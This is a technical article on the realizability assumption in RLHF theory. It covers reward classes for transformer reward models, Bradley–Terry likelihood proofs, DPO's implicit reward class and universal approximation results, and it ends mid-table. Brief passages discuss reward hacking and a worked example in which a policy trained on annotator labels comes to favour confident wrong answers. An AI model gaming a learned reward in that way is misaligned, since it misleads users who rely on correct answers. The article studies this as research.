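# Reward-class realizability for neural reward models

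## The assumption and the step in a guarantee that uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data, in which annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to generate responses that the reward model rates highly.

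A typical theoretical guarantee for this procedure is that, given enough comparisons, the resulting language model does nearly as well as some chosen competitor, measured by a true reward that underlies the annotators' choices. Such guarantees usually assume realizability, meaning that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent.

### From comparisons to a policy

A reward model is a network that gives a prompt $x$ and a response $a$ a single score $r(x,a)$. Developers usually build it from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, which converts a text into vectors through many successive layers. They remove the last layer, whose job was to predict the next word, and attach a reward head: a linear map from the last hidden state $\phi(x,a)$, a vector of $d$ numbers, to the score,

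$$r_\theta(x,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,a) \rangle .$$

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this form with $\phi$ known and fixed, so only $\theta$ has to be estimated. They note in a footnote that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, could also train $\phi$ during reward learning, and that they freeze it for simplicity. The reward class $\mathcal R$ is the set of all score functions the reward model can represent, fixed before anyone sees the data. The same formula therefore gives a $d$-dimensional linear family when the features are frozen, but every function the whole network can compute when they are trainable.

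To connect scores to choices, the standard theory uses the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that an annotator prefers response $a^1$ to response $a^0$ is

$$P_r(a^1 \succ a^0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a^1)}}{e^{r(x,a^1)}+e^{r(x,a^0)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

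Suppose there are $N$ comparisons, and let $y_i=1$ if the annotator chose $a_i^1$ and $y_i=0$ otherwise. Write $\Delta_i r$ for $r(x_i,a_i^1)-r(x_i,a_i^0)$. The log-likelihood of a candidate reward is

$$L_N(r)=\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i r) + (1-y_i)\log \sigma(-\Delta_i r)\Big],$$

and training looks for the fitted reward $\hat r$, the member of $\mathcal R$ with the largest $L_N$. (Real training may stop short of the maximum. The theorems generally suppose that it gets there.)

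The last step treats the language model as a policy $\pi(a\mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The usual objective is the expected fitted reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which penalises the policy for drifting from where it started. As Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, recall, the best policy for this objective has a closed form:

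$$\pi(a\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\, \exp\big(\hat r(x,a)/\beta\big).$$

Errors in $\hat r$ therefore change the odds between responses exponentially. If $\beta=0.1$ and the reward model overrates one response by half a point, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

### What realizability says

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, the function that a guarantee assumes to have generated the labels. Only differences of $r^*$ within a prompt affect the choices. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, make the point explicitly: replacing $r(x,a)$ by $r(x,a)+b(x)$, for any function $b$ of the prompt alone, leaves every pairwise preference unchanged. No quantity of comparisons could recover $b$, so it would be unreasonable to ask the class to contain it. Realizability, stated with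 that allowance, is the claim that

$$\text{there exist } r\in\mathcal R \text{ and } b \text{ such that } r^*(x,a)=r(x,a)+b(x) \text{ for all } x \text{ and } a .$$

From here on, $r^*\in\mathcal R$ is shorthand for this.

Papers handle the shift in different ways. Zhu and colleagues remove an ambiguity in the parameters by requiring the coordinates of $\theta^*$ to sum to zero, while Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, enlarge the reward class by a constant. The shift is harmless for ordinary policy optimisation, because a term that depends only on the prompt cancels when the closed-form probabilities are normalised. It matters when the developer wants an absolute level of reward. Latham and Moharrami, for example, study a problem with a minimum welfare level for a protected group, and this threshold has no meaning until the zero point of the scale is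 fixed.

Realizability is a separate assumption from the Bradley–Terry link. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) first assume that the preference probability equals $\Phi(r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_0))$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$ are the two items compared and $\Phi$ is an increasing link function, such as the logistic $\sigma$. They then assume that $r^*$ lies in the reward class.

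Realizability can fail even when the Bradley–Terry link is correct. Suppose a prompt has three responses, short, medium and long, and annotators follow Bradley–Terry perfectly with true rewards $r^*$ of 0, 1 and 0, so they tend to prefer the medium one. Suppose also that the reward model's only feature is length, coded $-1$, 0 and 1, so its scores are $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$. No choice of $\theta$ scores the medium response above both others, and adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change this, so $r^*$ is outside $\mathcal R$.

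The opposite failure is link misspecification, where the class contains $r^*$ but the logistic formula is wrong. For example, if annotators click at random one time in five, even an enormous reward difference produces a preference probability of only 90%. A bigger network does not in general fix this. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link is unknown, the comparisons can leave the optimal policy undetermined, even with only two candidate links. They also note that some preferences fit no reward at all. If annotators tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, an increasing link that maps a zero difference to one half would need $r^*(A)>r^*(B)>r^*(C)>r^*(A)$. This is impossible, so there is no $r^*$ for $\mathcal R$ to contain.

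### The inequality

Where does a proof actually use $r^*\in\mathcal R$? The argument of Zhan and colleagues is a good place to look, since it allows general classes, neural networks included. It begins with a bound that holds, with high probability, for every $r$ in the class at once. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\|P_r-P_{r^*}\|_1^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{c}{N}\Big( L_N(r^*)-L_N(r)+\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}\Big).$$

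The left side is the average squared error in predicted preference probabilities, over prompts and response pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. On the right, $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class. It is roughly the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member to a given accuracy. (Zhan and colleagues use the closely related bracketing number, which they say is of the same order here.) Nothing so far requires $r^*$ to be in $\mathcal R$. The bound implies that any candidate that explains the sample about as well as $r^*$ also predicts about as well as $r^*$.

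Now put $r=\hat r$. The proof needs to get rid of the difference $L_N(r^*)-L_N(\hat r)$, and it can do so because

$$\boxed{\,L_N(\hat r)\;\ge\; L_N(r^*)\quad\text{if } r^*\in\mathcal R\,}$$

The fitted reward $\hat r$ has the highest likelihood of all the candidates, and $r^*$ is one of them, so the log-likelihood of $r^*$ minus that of $\hat r$ is at most zero. This holds even if the labels are noisy and $\hat r$ has partly fitted the noise, because overfitting only raises the likelihood of $\hat r$. The proof can therefore drop the difference, which leaves an error of at most $c\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/N$. For a class of fixed dimension, this bound goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

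One more step turns errors in probabilities into errors in rewards. Where the logistic curve is nearly flat, a small error in probability can hide a large error in reward, so the bound picks up a factor $\kappa^2$, where $1/\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve over the allowed range:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\big|\Delta\hat r-\Delta r^*\big|^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}.$$

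If reward differences can reach 5 in either direction, $\kappa$ is about 150 and $\kappa^2$ about 22,600. This factor is large but constant, so more data can still compensate for it.

If $r^*$ is outside $\mathcal R$, the boxed inequality is no longer justified, because $r^*$ may fit the data better than every reward in $\mathcal R$. In the three-response example, suppose the data compare each pair equally often. By symmetry, the best available $\theta$ approaches zero as $N$ grows, so the fitted model's probability for each response in a pair approaches 1/2. The log-likelihood under the true reward is higher by about 0.074 nats per comparison on average, so $L_N(r^*)-L_N(\hat r)$ is around 740 after 10,000 comparisons and around 7,400 after 100,000. Dividing by $N$ gives about 0.074 in both cases, so this term does not shrink with more data, although the class-size term does.

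The problem affects the fitted reward as well as the proof. The fitted reward rates the three lengths alike, even though annotators choose medium over either of the others 73% of the time. More generally, Latham and Moharrami warn that under misspecification, an error bound must include approximation error, the distance from $r^*$ to the class, and that this error need not vanish with more preference data.

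Other proofs use the assumption in a slightly different form. Liu and colleagues study an algorithm that judges each policy by a deliberately unfavourable reward. For a policy $\pi$, the algorithm minimises over $\mathcal R$ the sum of a weighted reward value of $\pi$ and the loss on the preference data. Their proof bounds that minimum by substituting $r^*$:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\{\eta V_r(\pi)+\ell(r)\big\}\;\le\;\eta V_{r^*}(\pi)+\ell(r^*),$$

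where $V_r(\pi)$ is the value (relative to a baseline policy, and less the divergence penalty), $\ell$ is the average negative log-likelihood and $\eta$ is a weight. A minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at a member of the set, and the proof cites $r^*\in\mathcal R$ at precisely this line. Without it, every reward left in the class might flatter the policy, and the supposedly cautious estimate could come out too high.

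### From reward error to a policy guarantee

So far the error is an average over the kind of response pairs in the data, whereas an optimised policy may favour responses that were rare there. The coverage coefficient $C$ bounds the resulting loss of accuracy. Zhan and colleagues define it as the largest ratio, over rewards in the class, between the average error in reward differences when one response comes from the target policy and the other from a reference distribution, and the root-mean-square error on the data. When the reference matches one of the distributions that produced the data, $C^2$ is at most the greatest factor by which the target policy gives a response more weight than the data did. Their algorithm keeps every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum and chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set. Because $r^*$ is in the set (which again needs $r^*\in\mathcal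 R$), the worst case is a genuine lower bound on the truth, and the shortfall against the target policy is at most

$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}} .$$

A tenfold increase in $C$ thus calls for a hundred times as many comparisons.

Coverage and caution are still needed when realizability holds. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the true reward is linear and the fitted parameters converge in a norm weighted by the data. In these cases, the policy that picks the highest-scoring response still has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one. A pessimistic version, under the same coverage assumption, has a shortfall that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$.

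Conversely, good accuracy on the data does not imply realizability. Suppose the three-response dataset compares only short with medium. The length model fits those comparisons perfectly in the limit, with $\theta=1$, but it gives its highest score to the long response, which annotators like no better than the short one. The definition above therefore requires equality for all responses, including those that no annotator saw.

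### A routine assumption

Liu and colleagues call the assumption standard in sample-complexity analysis, and it still is. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists a linear true reward among its "standard regularity assumptions", along with a bound on feature size, although its analysis takes rewards as given rather than learning them from preferences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also starts from a linear reward, and handles wider classes with an added approximation-error term.

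*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to a defence by connecting its stated assumption of "linear reward realizability" with the practice of training only the reward head on a fixed representation. That practice determines $\mathcal R$ but gives no evidence about whether $r^*$ lies in it, since a developer can fit a linear head to any labels. Latham and Moharrami, who make the linear assumption themselves, note that a fitted linear head does not by itself establish realizability. They add that their confidence bound does not automatically carry over to reward models whose features are trained jointly with the head, as InstructGPT's could be.

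Someone who wants to rely on such a theorem for a particular transformer therefore has to ask whether $r^*$ is in $\mathcal R$, which the paper could assume. Which functions does $\mathcal R$ contain, given the parts of the network that training may change and the limits on its weights? Whose reward is $r^*$ when many annotators supplied the labels? Do those annotators respond to anything that no setting of the weights could reproduce? If a larger class makes that less likely, how many more comparisons does it need? Could preference data show that $r^*$ lies outside $\mathcal R$, or would the failure look like ordinary disagreement between annotators? And if $r^*$ does lie outside, how much does the resulting error affect the policy?

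## Stating which rewards the model can represent and which reward is the true one

A trained reward model is a single function. To define a class $\mathcal R$ from it, one must specify which other functions to include: those obtained by changing only the reward head, by changing any of the weights, or by changing the size of the network, or those a particular training run could have reached. Each choice gives a different $\mathcal R$, and $r^*\in\mathcal R$ can be true for one and false for another. One must also specify whose reward $r^*$ is, since the annotators as a group, any one of them, and the company that hired them may want different things.

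### Four classes for one transformer

Suppose the developer starts from a checkpoint, a saved set of transformer weights $v_0$, and let $\phi_{v_0}(x,a)$ be the last hidden state it computes. The narrowest class freezes these weights and varies only the head:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{head}}=\big\{\langle\theta,\phi_{v_0}(x,a)\rangle:\ \theta\in\mathbb R^d,\ \|\theta\|_2\le B\big\}.$$

This is essentially the class of Zhu and colleagues, who also assume that no feature vector is longer than some $L$.

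The dimension $d$ severely restricts the class. For 5,000 prompts with two responses each, the true reward differences form a list of 5,000 numbers, but a head on 4,096 features can produce only a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. So $r^*$ has to satisfy at least 904 independent linear equations to be in the class, and a reward drawn at random would almost surely not satisfy them. Human preferences aren't random, and a language model's features may suit them well, but that needs separate evidence.

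The norm bound can also exclude $r^*$, no matter how good the features are. Scores in $\mathcal R_{\text{head}}$ lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, so if $LB=2$, no reward difference exceeds 4 and no predicted preference exceeds 98.2%. If annotators pick a correct answer over a wrong one 999 times in 1,000, the true difference is 6.9, which is above that limit. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that one response often strictly dominates another in practice, as when a question has a unique correct solution. A developer can raise $B$ to include such rewards, but allowing differences of up to 7 raises the factor $\kappa$ in the earlier bound to about 1,100.

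A wider class fixes the architecture (depth, width and so on) and lets training change all $p$ weights, up to a norm bound $W$:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{arch}}=\big\{\langle\theta,\phi_v(x,a)\rangle:\ (\theta,v)\in\mathbb R^p,\ \|(\theta,v)\|_2\le W\big\}.$$

It contains $\mathcal R_{\text{head}}$ as long as $W^2\ge B^2+\|v_0\|^2$, because the checkpoint's features are then among those available. The relevant architecture is the reward model's, which may be much smaller than the language model trained with it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give the example of InstructGPT, which has a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion.

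Claims that transformers can represent practically anything usually concern a third class, the union over all sizes and norm bounds:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{all}}=\bigcup_{m}\mathcal R_{\text{arch}}^{(m)} ,$$

where $m$ runs through the possible architectures and their bounds. If $r^*$ is in this union, some network represents it (how much the union leaves out depends on what transformers can compute). But the developer trains one network, and the $m$ that suits $r^*$ may be a different one. Nor can a guarantee simply take $\mathcal R_{\text{all}}$ as its class, because the union is infinite or astronomically large by the measures that enter such bounds, and the result would promise nothing.

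The remaining class follows what developers actually do. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, they often initialise the reward model from a fine-tuned language model. Let $A$ be the whole training procedure, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. Given the starting weights $w_0$, a dataset $\mathcal D$ and a random seed $s$, it returns final weights $A(w_0,\mathcal D,s)$. The class that fine-tuning can reach with $N$ comparisons is

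$$\mathcal R_{\text{tune}}=\big\{r_{A(w_0,\mathcal D,s)}:\ |\mathcal D|=N,\ s \text{ any seed}\big\}.$$

Provided the weights stay within the norm bound, $\mathcal R_{\text{tune}}$ is a subset of $\mathcal R_{\text{arch}}$, and possibly a small one. Assuming that $\mathcal R_{\text{tune}}$ contains $r^*$ is therefore stronger than assuming that $\mathcal R_{\text{arch}}$ does, but it is also less useful. The proof in the previous section needed the fitted reward to have at least the likelihood of $r^*$, and maximising over the class guaranteed that. A training run does not maximise over $\mathcal R_{\text{tune}}$. The optimiser might reach $r^*$ on some other dataset but, on the actual data, reach a function that fits them worse than $r^*$ does. If the average log-likelihood of the fitted reward falls short of the best in the class by at most $\varepsilon$, the bound still holds with an extra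 term $c\,\varepsilon$, but realizability doesn't help to bound $\varepsilon$.

### The class implicit in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It still has a reward class. Taking logarithms of the closed form for the best policy $\pi_r$ under a reward $r$, and rearranging, gives

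$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The last term depends only on the prompt, so realizability already allows for it. DPO drops it and treats the scaled log-ratio as the reward. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the language model can express, the implicit class is

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DPO}}=\Big\{\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}:\ \pi\in\Pi\Big\}.$$

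Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward has this form up to a prompt-dependent shift, and conclude that the reparameterisation does not constrain the class of learned rewards. The theorem shows that "some model" $\pi$ exists, but a given transformer may not be able to express it. When $\Pi$ is limited, $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal R_{\text{DPO}}$ exactly when the optimal policy $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$ belongs to $\Pi$. Shi and colleagues accordingly separate two conditions, that the reward class contains the true reward and that the policy class contains the optimal policy, and analyse all four combinations.

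One condition can hold without the other because a good policy may be harder to represent than a good reward. Suppose a prompt asks for the prime factors of a large number and $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to multiply the proposed factors. The policy writes its answer token by token, and at each token it has to weigh the options by how well their continuations will score, which amounts to computing the factors in advance. Whether $r^*$ is in the implicit class can also depend on $\beta$, because a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by $e\approx2.7$ when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

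### Why the class has to come first

Chen and colleagues study an online version of RLHF, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for annotators to compare. They state their realizability assumption as "There exists a set of reward functions $\mathcal R$ satisfying $r^*\in\mathcal R$." Read literally, this is true of every reward, because $\mathcal R$ could be $\{r^*\}$ or the set of all functions.

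What went wrong is the order of the quantifiers. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, spells out the order for ordinary classification. The learner has a fixed hypothesis space and the truth comes from a class of concepts. Realizability requires that for every concept in that class, the hypothesis space contains a function that agrees with it. The matching function may depend on the truth, but the space may not. In the notation used here, let $\mathcal T$ be the set of rewards that the developer considers possible. The two readings are

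$$(\forall r^*\in\mathcal T)(\exists\,\mathcal R)\ \ r^*\in\mathcal R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{for the given }\mathcal R:\ (\forall r^*\in\mathcal T)\ \ r^*\in\mathcal R .$$

The left-hand statement is vacuous. The right-hand statement requires $\mathcal T\subseteq\mathcal R$, which a particular network can fail to satisfy. Li and colleagues avoid the vacuous version by defining their linear class before assuming that it contains the true parameter. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the same order in its survey of earlier work, where the true function belongs to "the chosen class".

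It would be unfair to conclude that the result of Chen and colleagues is empty, since they introduce the assumption as saying that the class their algorithm uses is expressive enough, and their theorem makes sense on that reading. The theorem promises a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal after a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. Here $d$ is the dimension of a fixed feature map in which, by a further assumption, every candidate preference probability is linear. The size of $\mathcal R$ appears explicitly, so it's possible to see what the trivial choices would cost.

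If $\mathcal R=\{r^*\}$, the logarithm shrinks to $\log(1/\delta)$ and the size of the class adds nothing to the bound. But the algorithm takes as input the set of policies that are optimal for rewards in $\mathcal R$. That set now has one member, so the developer would need to know the answer before starting. At the other extreme, $\mathcal R$ could contain every reward function on 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, with rewards rounded to ten levels. This set has $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ members and certainly contains the rounded true reward. Its logarithm is about 2.3 million, so even if every other factor were 1, the bound would require more comparisons than there are responses. The assumption is informative only when $\mathcal R$ is both small enough for the bound to be useful and something the developer could have written down without knowing $r^*$.

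The earlier likelihood bound holds for every function in the class at once, provided that the class does not depend on the sample. A developer who trains networks of five sizes, keeps the one that fits best and reports the bound for that size alone has understated the class, which is the union of all five. Choosing the size on a pilot dataset and then collecting fresh comparisons would avoid this problem. In the extreme case, someone could define the class as whatever function training returned, but that class has size one and gives no information about $r^*$.

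Diochnos also gives a reason to require agreement everywhere, as the definition in the previous section does. A guarantee for every distribution must cover distributions that put all their weight on a point where the hypothesis and the truth disagree. An optimised policy can come close to such a distribution, since it may put nearly all its weight on one response.

### Whose reward

In Chen and colleagues' setup, as in most theory papers, a single function $r^*$ generates the annotators' choices and also scores the final policy. The natural candidates for $r^*$ don't serve both purposes equally well.

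One candidate for the true reward is defined by the labelling population. For each pair of responses, let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first to the second. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward difference between the two responses is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a reward function with these differences exists, it generates the labels by construction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that there is a true reward function "that mirrors human preference".

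The supposition that the class contains the true reward can fail even if every annotator follows Bradley–Terry. Suppose half the annotators assign rewards 0, 2 and 4 to responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. Across the population, B beats A and C beats B 69% of the time each, so both preferences have log-odds of 0.80. Under a single reward function, the log-odds of C over A would be the sum, 1.60, but they are 1.05 because C beats A only 74% of the time. No reward function reproduces all three probabilities, so a larger network would not help. Unanimous preferences are a simpler problem, since a probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds.

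Zhu and colleagues describe a labeller who ranks responses by her own preference, so the natural $r^*$ for her labels is her own reward. When many people label, their pooled log-odds generally don't correspond to any one person's reward or to the average reward. In the example just given, the average rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so C and A differ by 2, but their pooled log-odds are 1.05. Latham and Moharrami instead assume two groups with separate labels and separate true rewards, both linear in the same features, which makes two realizability claims. They also say that calling one of these rewards a protected group's welfare requires preferences from an identified group. A pooled dataset without annotator identities would not support that interpretation.

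The true reward can be defined as what the designers intend, which may depend on something annotators can't see, such as whether an answer is correct. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) identifies the true reward with "the human's intent" and reward hacking with the gap between that intent and the learned reward, though it grants that RLHF has no true reward function to work from. Under this definition, $r^*$ is the right function for scoring policies, but it need not be the function that generated the labels.

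Realizability for the population's reward says nothing about this one. Write $r_{\text{lab}}$ for the reward behind the labels, $r_{\text{int}}$ for the intended reward and $g=r_{\text{int}}-r_{\text{lab}}$. For any competitor policy $\pi$ and trained policy $\hat\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_{\text{int}}]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r_{\text{int}}]=\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_{\text{lab}}]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r_{\text{lab}}]\Big)+\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[g]\Big).$$

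A theorem that assumes $r_{\text{lab}}\in\mathcal R$ bounds the left-hand bracket. The comparisons contain no information about $g$, so neither more data nor a larger $\mathcal R$ reduces the right-hand bracket.

Suppose annotators who can't check the facts choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. Then $r_{\text{lab}}$ scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher. Let $r_{\text{int}}$ score the correct one 1 higher. A linear head with features for correctness and confidence can represent both rewards, so both are in $\mathcal R$, and the realizability assumption and the theorem both hold. Maximum likelihood still converges to $r_{\text{lab}}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that assigns the two answers equal probability, the trained policy gives the wrong answer about 4,800 times as often as the correct one.

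Chen and colleagues would probably reply that the annotators are the proper standard. They argue that in real use the same people, or the same kind of people, supply preferences in both training and evaluation, so benchmarks with a different judge offer little insight into how well an algorithm works. That is reasonable for a product meant to please its raters, but less convincing when the raters stand in for something else, as they do when the question has a correct answer. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the labels come from a trained reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The true reward there is the output of a known network, so an explicit class with that architecture and loose enough norm bounds would be guaranteed to contain it, which is not the case with human annotators.

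### What fitting recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons and ask which reward, if any, they contain. One of their results adds a less familiar candidate for $r^*$. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winning response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the losing one independently from a distribution $p_-$. Then Bradley–Terry holds exactly, with

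$$r(x,a)=\log\frac{p_+(a\mid x)}{p_-(a\mid x)} .$$

A developer could create preference data without annotators by labeling a strong model's responses as winners and a weak model's as losers. The "true reward" would then measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, which may be worth learning but doesn't represent anyone's values.

If no reward fits the comparisons, training still returns one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the fitted reward approaches the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often the data compare them. This weighting affects the predictions for the three responses above. In the population, C beats A 74% of the time. The fitted model predicts 78% if the data compare all three pairs equally often, and extrapolates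 to 83% if they compare only A with B and B with C.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the result on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no reward fitted them, while keeping the closest reward the same. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached that closest reward. The average error in predicted preference probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas on the unaltered preferences it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. The trained network had the same architecture as the one that defined the target, so an inability to represent the target doesn't explain the difference.

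Training returns a reward whether or not the class contains the true one, so a successful fit is weak evidence that it does. Latham and Moharrami make this point when they caution about fitted linear heads. They assume that the true rewards lie in the span of a fixed, known feature map. The map can be arbitrarily nonlinear, such as a frozen neural encoder, but $r^*$ must be linear in its output. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* assumes exact equality but calls linear modelling "a natural approximation" when only the head is trained, which is a weaker claim.

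An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues on real data illustrates how little one can conclude from fitting a reward model. They trained a linear head on each of four preference datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each and frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four heads on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate reward model. The heads agreed with the test labels on 74% to 82% of pairs, and the one trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82%. The 18% it got wrong could come from having only 10,000 comparisons, from frozen features that cannot express the separate model's reward, or from training labels that follow a different reward from the test labels. Even perfect agreement would show only that the head orders those pairs correctly, not that its reward differences are right.

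## Judging whether a transformer reward model could leave the true reward out

A successful fit can't settle whether $r^*$ is in the class, so anyone judging realizability has to reason about the class and the target directly. For transformers, two arguments are sound as far as they go but have opposite conclusions because they are about different classes. With $\mathcal R_{\text{all}}$, the union over all network sizes, no true reward could lie outside the class, because a large enough network can reproduce any scoring of any finite set of texts. But any particular network leaves out nearly every reward, and this is the argument that applies to $\mathcal R_{\text{head}}$ and $\mathcal R_{\text{arch}}$, where the size is fixed.

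### Every table of scores fits some transformer

Language models read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and accept a limited number at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens for prompt and response together, there are about $10^{4{,}699}$ possible texts. Because that number is finite, any reward function can be written as a table with one entry per text. If a single reward $r^*$ explains the annotators' choices, it is one of these tables, however unusual their preferences. If transformers can also fit every table, $\mathcal R_{\text{all}}$ contains $r^*$, and any errors a reward model makes must come from its size, its data or its training.

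The best-known support for this is the universal approximation theorem of Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* They treat a text of $n$ tokens as a matrix $X$ with one $d$-dimensional vector per token. Let $f$ be any continuous function from a closed and bounded set of such matrices to matrices of the same shape (a reward needs only one entry of the output). For every $\epsilon>0$, there is a transformer $g$ with trainable positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's place, such that

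$$\Big(\int \|f(X)-g(X)\|_2^2\,dX\Big)^{1/2}\le\epsilon .$$

The theorem also covers other averages of the error, but not the maximum. It assumes exact real arithmetic and leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that transformers include in practice.

Whatever $f$ is, each layer of $g$ needs only two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, so only the depth grows. The proof divides the input space into cubes of side $\delta$, small enough that $f$ varies little within each one. Some layers round the input to a corner of its cube. Self-attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the whole text, so the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. The remaining layers map those numbers to the value of $f$ for that cube. The network is in effect a lookup table, and it takes on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers. Ten tokens with four-dimensional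 vectors and $\delta=0.1$ require about $10^{41}$ layers. Yun and colleagues show that this exponential growth is necessary in the worst case, and they doubt that practical transformers, with their fixed depth, can distinguish contexts as exactly as the proof requires.

As stated, the theorem gives no guarantee for actual texts. They are finitely many points in a continuous space and don't affect the value of an integral, so $g$ could meet the bound and still score every real text wrongly. However, the result can be extended to cover them. Suppose $f$ equals $r^*$ at each text's matrix and is constant in a small ball around it. If all the texts are displaced by the same small amount $u$, the sum of $g$'s squared errors is tiny on average over $u$ when $\epsilon$ is small enough, so it is tiny for at least one $u$. The positional encodings are trainable and can add that $u$ to every input.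 A transformer can therefore approximate $r^*$ as closely as desired on every text.

Memorisation theorems go further and give an exact fit. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) consider $N$ texts, each with a label from a finite set, such as a reward rounded to ten levels. They construct a transformer of width 14 that outputs every label correctly. It has one self-attention layer, which takes a simple average, and its depth and number of parameters both grow like $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. The token vectors must have bounded length and be at least a minimum distance apart, which a finite vocabulary can satisfy. Text length, the number of labels and the ratio of the maximum vector length to the minimum distance may grow only polynomially with $N$. Two texts with the same last token and the same tokens in a different order must share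 a label, unless the token vectors encode position.

The construction uses few parameters, but each weight needs about $\sqrt N$ bits. For a million texts, that means on the order of 1,000 weights with 1,000 bits each. A million yes/no labels can form $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns, so a network that can reproduce all of them needs at least a million bits in its weights, or 62,500 weights at 16 bits each. Kajitsuka and Sato use this counting argument to show that their construction is close to optimal. They also cite an earlier result that, without assuming a minimum distance between inputs, memorising $N$ arbitrary points takes at least $(N-1)/2$ parameters.

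So "large enough" means large relative to the number of texts. For $10^{4{,}699}$ texts, even the $\sqrt N$ construction has around $10^{2{,}350}$ parameters, which is far too many to train.

### What a network of fixed size leaves out

Frozen features give the simplest example. Suppose a prompt has four responses, each either correct or wrong and either polite or rude, and the reward head sees only these two properties. Its score adds $\theta_1$ for correctness and $\theta_2$ for politeness. Suppose annotators value politeness only when the answer is correct:

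| Response | True reward | Closest score in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rude | 0 | −0.25 |
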